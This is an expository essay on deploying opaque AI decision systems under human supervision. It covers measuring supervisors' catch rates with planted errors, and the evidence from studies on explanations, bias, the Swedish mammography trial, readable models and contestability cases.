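Agreement is the same for the officer who checks well and the one who rejects files at random, because both reject 49. Their overall accuracy differs, but the officer who accepts everything scores almost as high on that measure as the one who checks well. The officer who rejects at random also scores slightly higher than the one who catches 45 of the 50 errors. That last officer wrongly rejects 95 files, and whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

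For each arrangement, the deployer therefore needs to know what share of wrong outputs supervisors reject and what share of right outputs they accept. For the officer who checks well, these shares are 60% and 98%.

In the pathology experiment, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with AI: when there was no countdown, they were off by 11.7 points on average, compared with 13.6 without AI. But the 25% line determines whether a sample is suitable for the DNA test, and experts followed the AI across it 67 times in all. In 38 of those cases, they moved from the right side to the wrong one. A laboratory that tracked only the average error would have missed these mistakes.

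Separate rates are useful in real work as well as in experiments. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared a judge's decisions with and without recommendations from the PSA, a risk score that can recommend cash bail. The recommendations did not significantly change the overall error rate, false positives or false negatives. The judge sometimes overrode them, but the analysis found no clear sign that the judge chose the right ones to override.

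Supervisors' own impressions, such as their trust in a system or their confidence, are a poor substitute for these rates. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that trust may predict whether people pay attention to a system and follow it, but people who trust it too much may not notice its errors. The pathology experts felt more confident with AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

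### Planting errors among ordinary files

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to put wrong outputs into the supervisor's normal work without marking them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fictional weapons to real X-rays. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes similar exercises for people who work with AI.

The town could run such a test as follows:

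1. Take past files in which an investigation established the facts, and remove the names.
2. Keep the system's real mistakes where there are enough of them. Otherwise, alter an output or an input to produce a mistake that the system could plausibly make.
3. Add files with right outputs from the same source, so that officers can't recognise a wrong output by the look of the file.
4. Mix all of these into the daily work. The software has to stop test files before anyone writes to an applicant.
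5. Record whether the officer accepts, rejects or refers each file, and how long it takes.
6. Show the officer the answer afterwards.

Officers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful, and so may a high share of wrong outputs. If an officer reviews forty files a day and the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the officer sees about two real errors a day. One planted error raises the total to three, but ten would raise it to twelve, and the officer would review as if taking an exam. The catch rate measured that way is probably the highest the town can expect in ordinary work.

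The planted errors should be of several kinds, because catching one kind says little about the others. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* found that both the damage from AI errors and the protection from a better design depended on the type of error. In the town's case, the test could include:

| Planted error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The register lists one move twice | The dates in the register |
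| The system treats an old payslip as current | The date on the payslip |
| The data omit a divorce that explains the moves | A call to the applicant |
| The score is too low for someone with undeclared income | Bank statements that the officer doesn't have |

If officers catch most duplicates but none of the low scores, they are checking the data well but have no means of checking the prediction. The average of the two catch rates is therefore useless to the town.

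A planted-error test covers only mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the town can have an expert independently analyse a random sample of files that officers accepted. The officer who checks well leaves 20 errors among 951 accepted outputs, so a sample of 200 would contain about four. That is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but even one could reveal a kind of mistake that nobody had planted.

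### How many planted errors are enough

A test with a few planted errors gives only a rough answer. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of planted errors)

If officers catch 60% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the true rate could be from 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors, the margin falls to about 7 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 1,000 planted errors.

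Comparing two arrangements requires more planted errors. Suppose officers with an explanation catch 50% of the errors and officers without one catch 60%. With 200 planted errors in each group, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is almost 10 points, so the town could only just conclude that the difference was real. With 50 in each group, the margin is about 19 points, and the town could not tell whether the explanation did harm, helped or had no effect.

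Five officers who each get one planted error a day will see 200 in 40 working days. Waiting for natural errors would be slower. At an error rate of 5%, it would take 4,000 outputs to get 200 errors, and someone would have to establish the right answer for all 4,000.

The formula assumes that the results are independent, which isn't quite true if 200 results come from five people. One officer who never opens the register will miss every duplicate, and a different group of five might not include anyone like that. The town should look at each officer's results separately, but it shouldn't rank the officers on only 40 planted errors each. If the 200 errors are split evenly among four kinds, there are 50 of each, so the margin for each kind is back to about 14 points.

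### Comparing with prediction-only support

The officers might have caught the same 60% of errors without the explanation, so the town needs a comparison group that sees the score alone. It can assign files to the two versions at random, with the same time limits and access to records. Since Haag's meta-analysis found that explanations added very little on average, the town shouldn't assume that its explanation is an exception.

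In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues made this comparison with 200 people who classified prices with the help of an AI. Some also saw a feature-importance explanation. The researchers separately counted the times people gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice and the times they corrected a wrong answer by following right advice.

The explanations had opposing effects on how often people followed wrong advice. They made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer people following wrong advice. But they also made people trust the system's competence more and see it as more responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with following wrong advice more often. There was no comparable pattern for right advice. The experiment varied only whether people saw an explanation, so it provides weaker evidence about the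 role of trust and responsibility than about the explanation itself. A deployer can still use the finding by making clear to supervisors that the decision is theirs.

Asking officers about the explanation can help show why they missed an error. After the decision, the town could ask what the 0.17 next to "two changes of address" means, and which record would show whether the moves took place. Asking about the register before the decision would prompt the officer to open it. An officer who can't answer needs a clearer explanation or more training. If the officer answers correctly but still accepted a duplicate, the cause is more likely to be lack of time, workload or habit, which rewriting the screen won't fix. These questions can't replace the planted errors, because an officer can understand an explanation and still not notice an error.

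### Explanations that led to wrong rejections

A deployer that looked only at whether staff used the AI's advice would have drawn the wrong conclusion from an experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 real proposals for a health challenge. The screeners decided which proposals should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

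Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal when they had AI support, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, which screeners could check against the application. When the grounds were subjective and there was less to check, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded in the same way.

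To find out whether these rejections were right, the researchers later compared the decisions with those of an independent expert panel. According to the November 2026 abstract published by the research group TECHNIS, bare recommendations improved the decisions but rationales did not. With a rationale, people followed the recommendations more closely, mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejection, and as a result they turned down many more proposals that the panel would have passed. The researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

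The team's reports differ on whether screeners did better with AI rationales than without AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper based on 3,002 decisions from the same experiment, reported that they did better with either kind of AI support. The later abstract reports an improvement only for the bare recommendations. In both reports, the rationales did not improve on the bare recommendations.

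The panel's opinion may also be wrong, since nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but most were community screeners. Neither point affects the comparison between rationales and bare recommendations, because both groups had the same kinds of screeners and were judged against the same panel.

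Mouse-tracking data from the experiment point partly in the other direction. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more overrode it more often, especially if they were given a rationale. Lane and colleagues read this as a possible sign of closer scrutiny, but people who already disagreed may also have clicked around to find support for their view.

Wrong rejections are particularly easy to overlook when screening proposals, because nobody reviews a rejected proposal again, whereas a weak one that passes gets another review in the next round. Suitable applicants rejected by a CV-sorting tool are overlooked in the same way. A deployer should therefore plant both wrong rejections and wrong approvals among the decisions being reviewed, and report a catch rate for each.

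### Overseers who passed on discrimination

A supervisor can also miss an error because no single output looks wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

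The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

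Simple arithmetic shows why an even-handed overseer isn't enough. Suppose a system recommends 60% of male applicants and 50% of equally qualified female applicants, and the overseer reverses 10% of all recommendations without regard to sex. The final shares are

men: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 58%

women: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 50%

The overseer has treated every recommendation alike and left 8 of the 10 points of discrimination in place. To remove the gap, the overseer would have to reverse more of the rejections of women than of men. But, as in Amsterdam, the overseer can't see the gap by looking at single files.

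A deployer can test whether supervisors correct biased recommendations by using pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's sex or nationality. The system's recommendation should favour one file in each pair, and different supervisors should review the two files so that nobody notices the match. If the final decisions differ as much as the recommendations did, the review is not correcting the bias. Whoever monitors the system as a whole should also compare the groups' results in real cases, since the planted pairs contain only the bias the deployer put there.

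A deployer that makes up the recommendations can control the size and direction of the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used simulated recommendations and explanations for this reason. The paper states that this limits how far its results apply to real systems, particularly because those may be more or less persuasive. The town can reduce that problem by starting from its own system's recommendations and explanations and changing only what the test requires.

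## Deciding whether to use a system its supervisors cannot check

A deployer that tests its supervisors with planted errors may find that they miss most of them, with or without an explanation. It then has to decide whether to use the system. Some philosophers and medical researchers think that proven accuracy is enough to justify using it. Others want a model simple enough to read, or hold that people have a right to understand and contest decisions about them, however accurate the system is.

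### Accuracy as a sufficient reason

The philosopher Alex John London defended the accuracy view for medicine in 2019. He argued that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable harms patients, since the system will miss more diseases and send more patients for needless tests (recounted in Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*). Doctors also use many treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked.

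In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) consider current explanation methods unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They call instead for thorough validation, which means testing a system's answers against known results.

On this view, patients gain on average even if supervisors catch none of the system's errors, as long as it is right more often than whatever it replaces and its mistakes are no more serious.

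The argument for trusting a system because it tested well depends on the test resembling the system's later work. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This matched the records, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A defender of accuracy can reply that the first model was right about deaths under standard care, and that a hospital should use a model only for the task it was tested on.

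A system can also pass a test for a bad reason. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment and not the patient. Testing at another hospital may not reveal such a shortcut. Lee and co-authors, quoted in HealthExec, warn that the same shortcuts can appear in both the original data and data from elsewhere.

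Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue for using both validation and explanation. They say developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone spends years on a trial. They also think a doctor can judge an explanation that cites a patient's glucose level more easily than one that highlights part of an image. That is plausible, but such an explanation mainly helps the doctor catch wrong inputs and missing information.

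### What the radiologists saw in the Swedish trial

The best example of trust based on results is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

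*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
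|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The estimate was 12% fewer, with a margin of error from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its aim but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

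The radiologists saw the score from the start, without an explanation of how the system had reached it. For mammograms that scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots and scored each one. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image and switched them on. They showed where to look but not why a spot was suspicious, and a trained radiologist could examine the spot directly.

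Radiologists in the trial were told to recall every woman the system placed in the riskiest 1% for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, covers the trial's first 80,000 women. Radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in the riskiest group, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. They overrode the system for the other 301. Some of those women may have had cancers that appeared later, so the figures don't show how often the radiologists were right to override it.

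The trial randomised the whole procedure, so its results reflect any overreliance or underreliance by the radiologists. A hospital can adopt the same procedure without knowing why the system gives one woman a score of 9 and another a 10. But the trial can't separate the effects of the score, the marks and the single reading, and it doesn't show that the system would do as well without radiologists or with a layperson supervising it.

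The results also come from 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one site, using one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the system too much over time, and say hospitals would need to monitor its performance. The trial began in April 2021, and its final results were published in January 2026. Developers keep updating such software, and the researchers plan to store the mammograms to test newer versions on them.

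Few deployers have evidence like this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for tasks such as spotting abnormalities in breast screening and colonoscopy, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. The benefits officer's town has no such trials of its fraud score.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that organisations often don't need an opaque model in the first place. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age or income, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

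- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Fewer inputs also make data-entry mistakes less likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% with three.

Rudin doesn't think explaining an opaque model afterwards is an adequate substitute for using a readable one. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the supervisor can't tell which ones.

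Cynthia Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden on the deployer to show that no readable model of similar accuracy exists.

A judge still can't tell from a readable model whether a particular 19-year-old man will be arrested again, but can see at a glance that the rules leave out how serious the current offence is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it. She concedes that readable models can take a lot of effort and expertise to build, and that interpretability is harder to define for images.

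Her proposal conflicts with the accuracy view only where the opaque model is more accurate. Suppose an opaque fraud model is right in 82% of 1,000 files and a readable one in 81%. If officers catch 20% of the opaque model's 180 errors, 144 remain. The readable model makes 190 errors, so it does better if officers catch more than about 24% of them without rejecting more correct outputs than they would with the opaque model. If the opaque model were right in 90% of files and officers still caught 20% of its errors, 80 would remain, and officers would have to catch about 58% of the readable model's errors to leave as few. The town can measure these catch rates before it chooses by planting errors for officers to find.

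### When people have to be able to contest a score

Neither comparison includes the person affected by the decision. Buijsman summarises several arguments that people have a claim to explanations even if these don't improve the results. People need to know why a decision was made so that they can speak up for themselves, plan their lives around the rules and hold those in power to account.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017) concerned a school district that used teachers' low scores as grounds for ending their contracts but did not check the scores. A software company calculated them from students' test results and kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. To correct a mistake in one teacher's data, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed every other teacher's score.

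The teachers argued that this violated their constitutional right to a fair procedure. A federal judge refused to dismiss that claim because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge rejected their other main constitutional claims. The two sides settled before trial, so the court never made a final ruling against the score. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

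Proof that the scores were accurate on average would not have helped a teacher if someone had entered the students' results wrongly. The district's managers could not have caught the error either. The teachers mainly needed the data and enough of the method to repeat the calculation, and a plain-language list of factors would have helped them very little.

Defenders of opaque systems point out that people can't fully explain their own judgments either. The United Nations University's *Rational opacity* answers that others can question a human judgment, appeal it and eventually overturn it, whereas a biased system can process millions of decisions a day. This is a good reply where appeals work, but a school principal's unfair opinion can be as hard to disprove as a system's score.

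Other philosophers would ask for a justification instead. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue in *All you need is…. justification* (2026) that showing why a decision is correct serves people better than showing how an algorithm works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu conclude in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. A bank statement can justify refusing a benefit, but the Houston score had no comparable justification because no separate record showed how much a teacher had contributed to the students' results.

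*Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring explanations that a second program adds to an opaque model. But it accepts, in a passage that Pearson quotes, that in some contexts a fair procedure may justify using a readable model that is less accurate.

A deployer can also choose to keep a system secret when nothing technical requires it. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the insurer UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about nH Predict, a system linked to refusals of rehabilitation care. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to hand over internal policies, training materials and employee performance records. These documents could show whether staff were free to depart from the system's output, without anyone having to explain the model's calculations.

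### Whether better outcomes require explanations

Buijsman argues that the accuracy view falls short even if accuracy is the right standard, because the final decisions have to be accurate and a person usually makes them using the system's output. In one experiment he cites, 181 recruiters assessed job applicants with the help of an AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort. In another experiment, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that at first gave only correct answers. Those who saw the answers without explanations relied on it more, and kept doing so when its answers got worse.

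He also argues that mistakes are harder to correct when no one can find out how the system reached its decision. Someone who disputes the reasoning behind a decision, and not just the facts, has to know what the reasoning was. An organisation that can't find out why a system made a mistake will struggle to prevent the next one. So a system that looks better when it is introduced may lead to worse decisions over the years.

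The evidence supports the first half of this better than the second. The evidence on recruiters shows that a deployer has to test the person and the system together, as the Swedish trial did, but it doesn't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that feature importance and similar methods have made little or no difference in experiments, and infers that they failed to make the systems understandable. That may be true, but if an explanation counts only when it works, no experiment can count against explanations. The studies he cites in their favour used explanations that made the answer easier to check, so they support explanations of that kind, not explanations in general.

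He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He advises changing what the system does. One hospital system suggests tests that would settle whether a patient has sepsis, rather than making the diagnosis itself. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis. A health insurer pays claims automatically if they score high enough, and an employee assesses the rest without AI.

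With that arrangement, no claim fails because of the score alone, but the system still has some effect. The employees know that a file has reached them because the system did not approve it, and if the system approves fewer valid claims from one group, that group waits longer and faces more scrutiny.

### Supervision in name only

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they assign people tasks the evidence suggests people can't do. He argues that such policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then blame the supervisor when something goes wrong. An article on AIhub calls the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish, and adds that the system gets the credit for many failures the supervisor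 prevents.

Supervision is sometimes more than nominal. The call workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, and the Swedish radiologists overrode most of the highest-risk flags. Green's objection applies where nobody has measured what the supervisors catch. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed supervision works. Both would then go to public review before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

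A deployer can credit supervisors only with the share of errors they have been measured to catch. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 5% wrong. If supervisors catch 20% of the 500 errors, 400 remain. If the deployer can accept no more than 100, supervision doesn't justify using the system unless the catch rate rises to at least 80%.

### What a deployer can do instead

One option is to use a simpler model that people can read. This suits decisions based on records, such as those about benefits and loans, especially if people need to contest the result. The deployer should ask the provider how accurate the best readable model is on the same data. A provider that has never built one has no basis for claiming that the opaque model is worth its drawbacks.

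An organisation can limit what it uses the system for. The clinic that receives photographs of moles, for example, could use high scores to bring appointments forward but never use low scores to delay them. A wrong high score would then lead to an unnecessary urgent visit, and a wrong low score would leave the patient no worse off than without the system, as long as the extra urgent visits don't crowd out other patients. The receptionist wouldn't have to judge the scores, but the clinic would give up most of the time it hoped to save.

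The deployer can run the system on its own cases without showing anyone the output, then compare the answers with what later turns out to be true. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) calls for repeating local tests instead of relying on one test elsewhere. The number of serious cases matters more than the total. If a clinic tests 1,000 photographs and the system recognises all 20 melanomas among them, it could still be missing up to 14% of melanomas (at 95% confidence). Local validation doesn't help if the records don't contain the correct answers, as with Amsterdam's subjective fraud labels or the Houston scores.

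**Organisations can start with expert review and reduce it in stages.** Utah is trying this with a system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the system, made by Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Patients can't check its choice, and under US device law an explanation wouldn't exempt software for patients from regulation.

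| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to an error the physician notices |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription | The patient never gets the prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | The patient may already have started treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Most errors are outside the sample |

The narrow list limits the harm while the physician gathers evidence. But if the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 without one it could still be as high as 0.6%. A small weekly sample can also easily miss errors. If 2% of all prescriptions were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain an error in only about one week in three.

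These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. A deployer that copies this model should therefore have the physician analyse some cases independently, and should ask patients later how the treatment went. It should move to the next stage only if the error rate is low enough, because reaching the 500th patient is not by itself evidence of safety. It should also return to full review after a major software update.

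**A deployer can monitor outcomes instead of checking single cases.** A screening programme can learn what it missed by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due, even though nobody could see the mistakes at the time. But a clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect only about 16 interval cancers over two years, and chance alone could easily make that 12 or 20, so it might take several years to notice that the system had become moderately worse. Monitoring therefore works best when decisions are frequent, their results are known quickly, and the deployer can repair any harm.

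A deployer should not use the system if a wrong output could do serious harm, nobody could recognise the error in time, and the deployer has no trustworthy results from comparable cases. It also should not use the system if the person affected would have no real way to contest the decision, even if the average results look good. Both situations applied when Houston used the scores to end contracts.

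Rejecting a system has disadvantages too. In the Swedish control group, two radiologists read each woman's scans without an opaque score, and screening found 76 fewer cancers than in the other group. The deployer should therefore compare the system with its current way of making decisions, including the errors its staff make and the time they take. If it can't show that the system would do better, it has no reason to ask supervisors to take responsibility for outputs they can't check.
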